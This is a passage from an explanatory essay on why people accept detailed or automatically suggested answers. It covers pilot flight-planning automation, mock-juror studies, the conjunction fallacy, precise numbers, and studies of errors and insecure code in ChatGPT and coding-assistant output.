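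Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, as did three in the request group and one sketcher, who drew it himself. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", which compares the four pilots in the automatic group with the one sketcher. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples. The result is good evidence that experienced pilots can choose a plan like this one, but weak evidence about how much more often they do so when the plan appears automatically.

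In the request group, a pilot's request determined whether he saw the poor plan. If he asked for no turbulence and no rain, the computer offered the eastern route. If he allowed a little of both, it offered a western one, which the researchers considered much better. The stricter request produced the more dangerous route because it applied only to the weather in the forecast. One pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain in each of the first three scenarios and flew the computer's route every time. In Case 3 he therefore got the western route, but he might well have accepted the eastern one if he had asked for smooth air.

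Nine of the ten pilots given the automatic suggestion worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the request group. So at least three of the four who accepted the suggestion and flew east had prepared an alternative.

Smith and colleagues describe one of these pilots in detail. He compared the computer's suggested route with the original one before he looked at any weather. He then sketched a western route, found moderate turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet along the last third of it, and rejected it. That left the computer's route, so he took it. But in the debriefing he said he would prefer the western route. A pilot in the request group also found moderate turbulence on his western route, but he raised the altitude of one leg to avoid it and flew west.

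The table gives the number of pilots in each group of ten who ended up with the computer's plan. For Cases 2 and 4, it counts everyone who passed the storm on the same side as the computer's route.

| Case | Computer's plan | Sketching group | Request group | Automatic group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Sound | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Defensible | 5 | 5 | 7 |

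The automatic group chose the computer's plan in 26 of 30 decisions when it was acceptable and in 4 of 10 when it was poor, which gives a discrimination (d′) of about 1.4 and an acceptance threshold of about −0.4. The sketchers, who saw no suggestion, chose the same plans in 13 of 30 and 1 of 10 decisions, respectively, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a threshold of about +0.7. On these figures, the suggestion barely changed the pilots' ability to separate good plans from bad but made them much more likely to choose whatever the computer proposed. The figures are only a rough guide, because only one scenario had a poor plan and it was also the hardest.

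### How a finished plan changes the search

Layton and colleagues attribute the effect to how pilots build a route. Their clearest example comes from Case 1, where a sketcher had to choose one leg at a time. At a waypoint coded DPR, he could continue along the north of the storm or turn towards the destination. He zoomed in on that part of the map and saw that the turn cut close to the forecast storm. This made him wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong, so he took the more cautious leg.

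A pilot with a finished route never had to make that choice. Of the 20 pilots in the request and automatic groups, 18 looked at the computer's route on the national map and judged it fine. Many never displayed the jet routes, which every sketcher had to use. One pilot asked for a route, checked its arrival time and fuel, and accepted it. These checks covered the route as a whole, and a pilot can't tell from total fuel or time that one leg depends on an uncertain forecast.

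Smith and colleagues conclude that an automatic suggestion affects both how pilots generate options and how they evaluate them. In Case 1 it mainly affected how they generated options, since pilots who already had a route saw little need to draw another. In Case 3 the pilots did draw other routes but compared them poorly. They rejected the western route for a single fault and kept the computer's route by default, showing no sign of having considered how uncertain the weather around it was.

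Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects. People using it drop an option as soon as it fails one criterion, without weighing its other merits. The strategy favored the computer's plan because the software had selected the eastern route for its lack of forecast turbulence, the criterion that the western route failed. No display measured the risk that made the eastern route a poor choice.

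The sketcher who flew east made a similar mistake without any help. He chose his route leg by leg and never compared east and west as a whole. He picked one waypoint because it was further from a storm in the west, and the next led to the gap between the two severe storms. He also planned the first part of the flight while looking at the forecast, although the current weather map showed no storm in the place he was avoiding. Choosing one leg at a time, which had made sketchers more careful in Case 1, led him to the worst route in Case 3. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

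The explanation is based on what the pilots said and which displays they opened, but a pilot can think about a risk without mentioning it. The researchers also worked out the details of the explanation for Case 1 after the fact. They had predicted in general that suggestions would make pilots think less about forecast errors, but had not expected this to matter in Case 1. They admit that, as designers, they had overlooked the uncertainty in the weather much as the automatic group did.

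### Why "overreliance" explains so little

Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" and "overtrusting" are shallow labels for why pilots accepted the poor plan. The words suggest that people accept a recommendation blindly, whereas most of the pilots in Case 3 looked for alternatives and tested them. The labels are also of little use to a designer. If the problem is that pilots never zoom in on the risky leg, the designer can change the display, but a report that pilots rely too much on the software doesn't identify anything to change.

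The objection is a good one if someone offers over-reliance as the cause of an error. The term is defined by outcome, so it means only that a person accepted a wrong answer, as some of the pilots plainly did. The cause has to be identified separately, and it can differ from case to case. Some of the engineering students who supervised the space capsule opened every reading they needed but did not take in what it meant. The pilot who rejected the western route understood the turbulence forecast but gave it too much weight. Both the students and the pilot over-relied on a machine, but a clearer display of the readings would have helped only the students.

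### Advice to designers and a repetition with dispatchers

Layton and colleagues considered it too simple a remedy to make people do more of the work themselves so that they stay alert. A tool that leaves people to search alone has its own drawbacks, which affected four out of ten sketchers in Case 2. Besides the sketcher who flew east, another went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

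Instead, they suggested that the computer should offer the best route on each side of a storm. A pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them, and might then ask which route would be safer if the forecast was wrong. The software could also warn when a route passed near a developing storm, or leave that route out. The display should make it obvious whether the weather shown is current or forecast. They also proposed that flight crews and dispatchers could review each other's routes, although a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator.

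The experiment did not test these ideas. The paper also warns that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

The pilots liked the software. One praised it, saying, "It's like delegating responsibility." Skitka's students who felt this way about their monitoring aid tended to make more errors.

In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who work on the ground and share responsibility for planning and changing routes. They wanted to know when a computer's suggestion improves or worsens a dispatcher's planning, and how it changes the dispatcher's thinking.

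*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) uses evidence from both the pilots and the dispatchers. "Brittleness" is the tendency of software to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. The usual protection is to let a person make the final decision. Smith and colleagues found that this protection depends on the software's role, because a recommendation that arrives early in a person's own evaluation can change how they assess the situation and compare the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly influence them to make a poor decision, even though they are supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

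### Whether it helps to form a view first

These results suggest that people should work out their own answer before they see the machine's, but the flight-planning experiment did not test this. The sketchers never received the computer's route, so they could not accept or reject it. A direct test would give everyone the same advice and vary only whether it came before or after their own attempt.

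Later evidence gives the rule partial support. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested a critiquing system, which leaves the work to the person and comments when it detects a possible mistake. Medical technologists who used it to identify antibodies made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across four cases than technologists who had no decision support. Advice that responds to a person's own attempt can therefore be useful. But because the comparison group received no advice, we cannot tell from this result whether the same software would have done worse by proposing a diagnosis at the start.

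Answering first does little to protect people from bad advice when they have little confidence in their answer. In the simulated drone strikes, participants answered before the robot did, but they were unsure of what they had seen and often changed their answers when the robot gave a different one.

In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people held on to their own view much more firmly. If having their own view made people resist advice, it made them resist good advice as well as bad. For the pilots, the same effect could mean fewer flights between the two thunderstorms in Case 3 and more flights into the headwind in Case 2.

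The rule probably works best when people have to examine the relevant evidence to form a view. Sketching made pilots more cautious in Case 1 because they could not choose the next leg without looking closely at the map. A pilot who only had to say "north" or "south" before seeing the computer's route would also have formed a view first, but could have done so without noticing how close the route came to the storm.

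## Mock jurors and the effect of trivial detail

The pilots could compare the computer's route with a weather map. Jurors who hear two witnesses contradict each other often have nothing to check the testimony against. *The Limited Diagnosticity of Criminal Trials* (Simon, 2011) describes their task in such cases as drawing the right inferences from the testimony itself, with no DNA match or surveillance footage to settle the question. Someone who reads a chatbot's instructions and looks no further is in much the same position. Both can still judge how much detail the account contains.

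### Milk Duds and Diet Pepsi

Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, asked people to read court cases and decide them as jurors would. In a civil case about a car accident involving a pedestrian, witnesses for the two sides gave conflicting accounts. The relative amount of detail on each side affected how credible the mock jurors found the witnesses and how they divided the blame. In a criminal case of robbery and murder, the amount of detail from the prosecution's witness affected judgements of guilt as well as credibility. When the mock jurors gave their reasons, some inferred that the more detailed witness remembered both the details and the offender better.

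Bell and Loftus published two more experiments in 1989, this time with details that had no bearing on the crime. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes both. In the first, the prosecution's witness gave more or less detail about items that a customer had dropped in a shop before the crime, and the amount of detail influenced judgements of the defendant's guilt.

In the second, college students read a short summary of a criminal case. The prosecution's witness identified the defendant as the culprit and the defence's witness disagreed. The defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items" in one version, and "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi" in another. The prosecution witness only ever mentioned a few store items, but in some versions she also said, when asked, that she could not remember what they were.

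When she admitted this, 47% of the mock jurors voted to convict if the defence witness had been vague, and 6% if that witness had named the items. When nobody asked her, naming the items made no statistically significant difference.

The students seem to have compared two memories. If detail worked simply by making a story more vivid, it should have helped the defence in both versions. The students also thought the defence witness remembered the culprit's face better in the detailed version than in the vague one, which fits the reasons mock jurors gave in 1988.

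The result also suggests that a few specifics may help a chatbot less than they helped the defence, because a chatbot's answer usually has no rival witness who has just admitted to forgetting something. But a customer who gets a precise refund procedure from a chatbot and "I'd have to look into that" from an employee is in a situation close to the one that produced the large effect.

Bell reports that trivial details had no significant effect in some studies, including four by Bell and Jones (1994) that tested whether such details made people seem more honest. This is compatible with the memory explanation, since a liar can invent a detail such as a can of Diet Pepsi as easily as anything else. Trivial details may also make people seem more honest, but by too little for those studies to detect.

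### Whether the jurors were wrong

The crime in the summary was invented, so there was no correct verdict. The experiment therefore shows that detail influences people, but not whether it misleads them. That depends on whether witnesses who remember the groceries are also better at recognising the culprit.

Bell reports that Wells and Leippe found the opposite in 1981. People who identified a culprit correctly remembered peripheral details less accurately. A plausible reason is that a witness looking at the groceries is not looking at the face. If this holds generally, the mock jurors counted the detail in favour of the defence witness when it was slight evidence against that witness. But one finding does not establish a general rule, and Bell thinks the whole subject needs more research.

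In a real trial, a detail may not come from the witness's own memory. Simon points out that witnesses usually testify months or years after the event, that the investigation can introduce errors, and that the evidence is often edited as the two sides prepare their cases.

### Ten steps, each 95% likely to be right

Detail has another drawback that has nothing to do with memory. An account is completely true only if every claim in it is true. Adding a claim can lower the chance of that, or at best leave it unchanged. In symbols, for any two claims A and B,

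P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The conjunction rule matters more for instructions than for most other kinds of text, because a procedure often fails if a single step is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives ten steps, each is 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With five steps it is 77%, and with 20 it is 36%. For a ten-step procedure to be 95% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

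Errors in real instructions are often not independent. When ChatGPT told people to import tablature into Soundslice, every step that involved the import failed for the same reason. If errors cluster like this, more procedures are entirely correct, and those that fail have several wrong steps at once. If we assume nothing about how the errors are related, the chance that all ten steps are right can be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

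### Linda and the conjunction fallacy

People often judge a claim to be more likely when it includes more detail, although adding a detail can never make a claim more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this error the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

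Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge a description's probability by how well it fits what they know. Feminism fits Linda and working in a bank does not, so adding feminism to the description improves the fit even though fewer women could match it. When the researchers left out the character sketch and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule.

Medical expertise did not protect physicians from this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank patients' possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the two symptoms together as more probable than the rare symptom alone.

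Instructions are less like the Linda problem than like the scenarios in another of their experiments, because one event leads to the next. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people, mostly professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and their average was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. The longer story seemed more likely because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman observe that a lawyer who fills in guesses about a motive may likewise make a case more persuasive, even though each guess can only make the full story less probable.

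The main objection to these experiments is that people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by rewording the statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The forecasters could not have made this kind of mistake because, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement and had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

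Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, make a more serious version of the objection, about the word "probability" itself. In everyday language it can mean that something is plausible, conceivable or supported by the evidence. Listeners normally assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. The description of Linda would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, so they conclude that the question must be about how well each option fits the description.

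To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who did not know the German word. Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases had a mathematical meaning. The most common were "possibility" and "correspondence".

In a second experiment, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave the description a purpose before the probability question. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, 27% of those who had made this rating broke the rule, compared with 82% of those who had not. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also asked 20 students to estimate how many of 200 women like Linda belonged to each group, and none broke the rule. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar improvement with a question about heart attacks, where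 65% of people broke the rule when they estimated percentages and 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fit each description.

The objection explains a good part of the Linda result. It explains bets less well, because the word "probability" does not appear in them. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the feminist bank teller. In a dice game, they offered $25 if a student's chosen sequence of colours came up. One sequence was identical to another except for an extra roll at the start, so it could never win unless the shorter one won too. But the extra roll was the die's more common colour, and 65% of the students who played for real money chose the longer sequence.

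Which side is right about the participants matters little to someone with a set of instructions. A user who takes "is this answer right?" to mean "is this answer coherent?" may judge coherence well, but the refund's arrival depends on whether the answer is right. More usefully, people made the error much less often when they counted cases, so a user could try asking how many out of 100 procedures like this one would work exactly as written. None of these experiments tried that with instructions, so it is only a suggestion.

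### When detail is evidence

The conjunction rule applies to the account as a whole, so it doesn't imply that a person who adds a detail is less likely to be right about everything else. Detail is evidence that a source knows the answer if sources that know the answer give details more often than sources that don't. For example, someone who has claimed a refund before can usually name the form and the deadline, while someone who hasn't will often be vague.

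Here is an invented example. A traveller asks a colleague how to claim a refund and thinks it equally likely that the colleague does or does not know. Suppose that people who know give a detailed procedure 80% of the time, and people who don't know do so 20% of the time. The colleague gives a detailed procedure. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the colleague knows is now

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

Now suppose the traveller asks a text generator that answers questions like this correctly half the time. It gives a detailed procedure in 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The chance that a detailed answer is correct is then 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

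| | Detailed when right | Detailed when wrong | Chance of being right after a detailed answer | Chance of being right after a vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Text generator | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

The detailed answer from the generator is hardly evidence, because nearly all its answers are detailed. A vague answer would be more informative, but the traveller would get one only 7.5% of the time.

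The rates are made up, but some evidence supports the difference between the two sources. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people were uncertain, estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate and to come from more confident people. Precision also carried some information that people's own confidence ratings did not. Kalai and colleagues describe tests that reward language models for guessing, which gives a reason to expect specific answers from the models whether or not they are guessing.

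The expensive mistake is to judge the generator by the colleague's rates. A traveller who does this is 80% sure of an answer that has a 51% chance of being right. Under the checking rule from the first section, with a $400 loss and a check that catches 80% of errors, the traveller will think the check prevents an average loss of $64, when it prevents $156. If the check takes $100 worth of time, the traveller will skip it even though it is worth doing.

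Trusting detailed answers can be sound with people and unsound with chatbots, so calling the habit gullibility is a little unfair. Over a lifetime, people correctly learn that specifics come from those who know. But when a source's right and wrong answers are equally detailed, the habit makes people readier to accept both. In signal-detection terms, their threshold for accepting an answer falls, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same.

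### Precise numbers as a sign of knowledge

A more detailed account is usually longer, and length alone can raise confidence. Numbers make it easier to separate the effect of detail from the effect of length, because "$63" is more precise than "$60" but just as short.

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested how people respond to this kind of precision in two experiments, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes. In the first, volunteers saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, some in round numbers and others with more digits, and judged how confident those people were. They thought the people who gave more digits were more confident. In the second, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of products with the help of suggestions from an audience, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers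 = more investment confidence*. When choosing advisers for later rounds, the participants preferred audience members who had suggested prices like "$63" to those who had suggested "$60".

People also expect a more precise estimate to have a smaller error. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to mark the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The dates were 140 days apart on average for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks".

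In another experiment, 84 people imagined renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike in difficult terrain. They could choose a cheaper device or pay more for one with a longer battery life. When the cheaper device's battery life was given as "up to 120 minutes", 57% chose it, compared with only 26% when it was given as "up to 2 hours". The finer unit apparently made people more willing to rely on the stated battery life.

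Zhang and Schwarz explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker is as informative as the situation requires, and no more precise than the speaker's knowledge allows. So "52 weeks" implies that somebody has worked out the schedule. If so, the effect should disappear when listeners doubt the source, and it did. Participants read that a car maker would release a new model in "2 years" or in "104 weeks". When the source was the company's chief research officer, those who read "2 years" expected any delay to last 17.6 months on average, while those who read "104 weeks" expected 9.6 months. When the source was a rumour on a fan website, the unit made no significant difference. The choice between "4 days" and "96 hours" also didn't matter when a power company with a record of falsifying its financial reports promised to restore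 electricity.

Participants gave weight to precision when the source was likely to have the knowledge behind it. This is evidence against the idea that precise numbers impress people regardless of the source. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* likewise says that people may take a forecast's precision as a sign of expertise unless the precision seems unwarranted.

In a later experiment, reported in *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) asked 112 people to estimate what shops pay for a DVD drive that sells for $30 or $29.75. When the price came from a retailer, people estimated that the shop paid $8.20 less than the round price but only $4.70 less than the precise one. Other participants saw a computer program fetch prices from three retailers and display the average. Precision made no difference to their estimates, which were $7.60 below the round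 price and $8.10 below the precise one. Zhang and Schwarz conclude that people don't treat a program as a speaker who has chosen a number for a reason.

Chatbot users may still be influenced by precise numbers. Participants had a good reason to read nothing into the 75 cents, because the average of three prices is often an uneven figure. A chatbot answers questions in full sentences, much as a shop assistant would, so users probably respond to it more as participants did to the retailer. If so, users are assuming that the chatbot, like a cooperative speaker, gives no more detail than it has grounds for, which a language model's training does not guarantee.

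People can value even an uninformative detail more than a correct generality. Zhang and Schwarz cite an experiment by Yaniv and Foster in which 80% of participants preferred the estimate "$18–$20 billion" to "$20–40 billion", although the true value was $22.5 billion and only the wider range contained it. The preference makes some sense, because the narrow range was nearly correct and the wide one would not be much help in making a plan. But a user who follows a nearly correct refund procedure may get no refund.

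### Specific answers from chatbots

The closest large-scale evidence about chatbots comes from experiments on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that, of the factors examined, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made best predicted how persuasive it was. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. This comparison is between models, so it does not show that one model's more detailed answers are less accurate than its plainer ones.

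*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers restricted an AI to about 12 such claims per conversation, instead of about 37. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This figure compares group averages, which nearly always show a cleaner pattern than individual results. The number of claims also predicted how persuasive the humans were, so the effect is not limited to AI.

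Newer models may also make more checkable claims in each reply. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made 2.01 such claims per message, about 2.9 times the figure from a 2025 study that used the same persuasion prompt. The newer model is the obvious explanation, though the two studies were not a controlled comparison.

None of this separates detail from length, because a conversation with 37 claims is normally longer than one with 12. A clean test would compare a specific answer with a general one of equal length and accuracy. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varied the specificity of chatbot answers while keeping length constant. In *Believing the Machine*, Shipton, Hartley and colleagues (2026) propose an experiment on how much ChatGPT-style answers elaborate, but they have not yet reported results, and elaboration usually adds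 words. For now, the claim that specific detail itself makes chatbot answers more believable depends on the research with witnesses and numbers.

### More to believe and more to check

Detail also gives a careful reader something to test. The chatbot's 90-day rule was specific enough for the airline's policy page to contradict it. A reply that refunds were "sometimes possible" would have been less useful to Moffatt but much harder to disprove. In the checking rule's terms, specific claims can raise the chance that a check finds an error.

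*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, but that five citations increased trust no more than one did. If people had valued the citations mainly as a way to check the answers, five should have increased trust more. It seems more likely that the presence of a source was reassuring in itself, although one good source may also be all a reader needs.

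*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who saw brief chatbot answers as vague and incomplete. One answer stated that people currently enter Portugal with a job contract, then said they could also enter with a job-seeker visa. None of the evaluators noticed the contradiction, though contradictions are among the easiest errors to check because they require no outside source. The paper suggests that readers feel more secure about longer answers, even though contradictions may be harder to spot in them.

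Readers who check usually test only some of the claims, and it matters which ones. If someone confirms three of the ten steps in the earlier calculation, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole procedure works rises from 60% to only about 70%, because seven steps remain untested. ChatGPT's first instruction for Soundslice was to create an account, which would have worked for anyone who tried it. But that success had no bearing on whether the site could import tablature, which the rest of the instructions depended on.

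## Programmers judging step-by-step chatbot answers

Programmers miss many false instructions from chatbots, although they should be better placed than most users to catch them. They can run the code in a chatbot's answer, which is usually quick and often exposes a mistake straight away.

### ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave the free 2023 version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked the replies sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, documentation and other online sources. They found incorrect information in 52% of the replies, and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. One error was enough for a reply to count as incorrect, so some of the 52% may still have solved the problem.

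ChatGPT made errors in 58% of its answers to rarely viewed questions and 45% of its answers to the most viewed ones. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account that models do worst on facts that rarely appear in their training text.

The 52% figure describes GPT-3.5, and assistants have become much better since. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) cites a rise in the share of coding prompts that models answer correctly, from 25% in June 2021 to 96% in April 2024. As of late 2026, the best coding agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they would surely get far fewer of the study's 517 questions wrong. The study is still useful because it describes the kinds of error GPT-3.5 made and how people missed them.

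Kabir and colleagues sorted the errors into four kinds. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers had several kinds of error. The last column is an inference from the examples, not a finding of the study.

| Kind of error | Share of wrong answers | Example | Would running the code expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | Listing the benefits of a programming technique when the user asked how to use it | Often not, since any code may work |
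| Factual | 36% | Claiming that a function solves a problem when it does not | Sometimes |
| Code | 28% | A loop that ends in a division by zero | Usually, if the test reaches the fault |
| Terminology | 12% | Labelling Python code as Perl, another language | Rarely |

Of the code errors, 48% came from wrong logic and 39% from functions and libraries that ChatGPT had misused or made up. Only 2% were in syntax, the grammar of a programming language, which a computer checks automatically.

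### The right correction in the wrong place

One wrong answer that Kabir and colleagues reproduce concerns a short program in C++. The program holds a list of ten numbers, in positions 0 to 9, and repeatedly asks for a position and a new value. If someone enters a position outside the list, it should print a message and stop. Instead it crashed. The program makes two tests, where i is the position:

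- **Storing:** if i ≥ 0 *or* i < 10, put the new value at position i.
- **Stopping:** if i < 0 *or* i ≥ 10, print "Index out of range" and end the program.

The fault is in the storing test. Every number is either at least 0 or less than 10, so the program will store a value even at position 12, which overwrites memory outside the list. The "or" should be "and". The stopping test is correct.

ChatGPT advised changing "or" to "and" in the stopping test. It said that this test would always succeed and that both of its conditions are true when i is 10, although 10 is not less than 0. After the change, the program stops only if i is both below 0 and at least 10. ChatGPT called this "not possible" in the last sentence of its answer. Following the advice would leave the original fault in place and disable the only line that ended the program.

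The answer reads well because it has a diagnosis, a reason, replacement code and a description of the result, as a good answer would. It also identifies the right kind of mistake, which is confusing "and" with "or". The human who answered the question pointed out that beginners often do this. The correct fix is the same substitution, but in the other test. A reader who checks only whether this kind of change fixes this kind of bug will be satisfied.

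Working through the stopping test with i = 10 would expose the false explanation in a few seconds. Running the program would also work, but only with the right input. If the programmer enters position 3, the program behaves the same before and after the change. With position 12, it crashes or carries on when it should stop. (The replacement code as printed also misspells a command, which the computer would report at once.)

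### What the programmers caught and missed

Kabir and colleagues recruited 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to find out whether people notice such errors. Each had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. All the answers were unlabeled and in the same format. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. The participants could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT.

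The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. The study was very small, with 12 participants judging about five questions each, for a total of 56 pairs of ratings. If ChatGPT's answer was wrong in about 35 of these, as the mix of questions suggests, the true rate of missed errors could easily be anywhere from 25% to 55%. The study also does not report how often participants rejected correct answers, so its results don't show whether they had trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones or were too ready to accept answers in general.

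Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so someone picking among them at random would get a wrong one about 63% of the time. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer roughly 20 times, so the difference between 77% and 63% is only about three answers. Overall, they rated the human answers as more correct, giving them an average of 4.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

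Ten of the 12 participants said they found errors by reading an answer through and looking for flaws in its logic. Seven looked up unfamiliar terms, and four compared the two answers with each other. All 12 ran code from at least one answer. But they had only about four minutes per question to read, test and rate two answers.

Kabir and colleagues report that participants often missed errors when checking meant running code in a development environment or working through long documentation. Participants tended to skip these laborious checks and reread the answer instead, which seldom exposes a well-written mistake. The study did not count how many errors of each of the four kinds participants caught.

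Seven participants said they missed errors because ChatGPT's answers were logical, comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although familiarity with the topic was not significantly related to missing errors. With 12 participants, the study could have detected only a strong relation. Participants correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's 81% of the time, so not knowing the source was probably not the main reason they missed errors.

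Ten participants named correctness as the main factor in their preferences. Four also liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, and one said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Participants may therefore have sometimes chosen a wrong answer while trying to choose the right one.

### When running the code does not help

A test run only shows what the program does with the inputs the programmer tries. The code can still fail on other inputs, solve the wrong problem, or be insecure. Insecure code is the hardest of these to notice because it does everything the programmer wants, but also lets an attacker make it do things the programmer didn't intend.

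In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 could not. The table gives the share of fully secure solutions. The last row adds up categories that the paper lists separately.

| Task | With the assistant | Without |
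|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a name to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote code with a well-known weakness called SQL injection, compared with one of the 14 without it. The code pasted whatever name a user typed straight into a database command. This works for ordinary names, so a normal test succeeds, but an attacker can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it.

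One participant got message-signing code that failed with an error because a line was missing. The participant worked out from the error message which library the program needed, wrote tests, saw the code pass them and submitted it. The code was insecure, and the participant had checked conscientiously, but only whether it worked.

In the number-formatting task, participants had to write a function that returned a number as text with commas, such as "7,000,000". About 12% of the people with the assistant submitted code that printed the number on the screen instead of returning it, and nobody in the other group did.

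On every task, people with the assistant were more confident on average that their code was secure. In the file task, those with insecure solutions rated their trust in the assistant's ability to write secure code at 4.0 out of 5, while those with secure solutions rated it at 1.5. The secure group had only four people, but the difference was in the same direction on the other tasks. Perry and colleagues also found that 87% of secure solutions differed substantially from the assistant's output, so most people who got a secure result had reworked what it gave them.

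The evidence that the assistant made the code less secure is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. When Perry and colleagues controlled for experience, student status and security classes, the difference between the groups did not meet their corrected significance threshold on any single task. Across all tasks together, it narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.056).

Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. In *Lost at C* (2022), 58 students wrote a program in C, and those with an AI assistant made at most 10% more critical security errors than those without one. Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into code editors, improved security on complex problems and made no significant difference on simple ones.

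Mousavi and colleagues then tested 44 professional developers, who each did one task with Copilot and another without it. The harder task was to connect a program to a user's Gmail account. With Copilot, 91% of developers got it working, in an average of 23 minutes. Without it, 45% did, in an average of 62 minutes. But none of the code the researchers assessed was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the developers knew that security counted. The developers rarely noticed. They said their solution was not secure in only 11 of 88 ratings after the tasks, and Copilot made no significant difference to this.

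So the false confidence may have less to do with AI than Perry's experiment suggests. People judge code by whether it works, whoever wrote it, so an assistant that produces working code faster gives them a reason to stop earlier.

Asking Copilot to check its own code for security helped with some errors. Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot, so the researchers added a request for a security review to the saved conversations. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard. It corrected only 42% of the cases where the program failed to verify which server it was connecting to, and it did not mention several missing protections in the Gmail task.

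### Install commands for packages that do not exist

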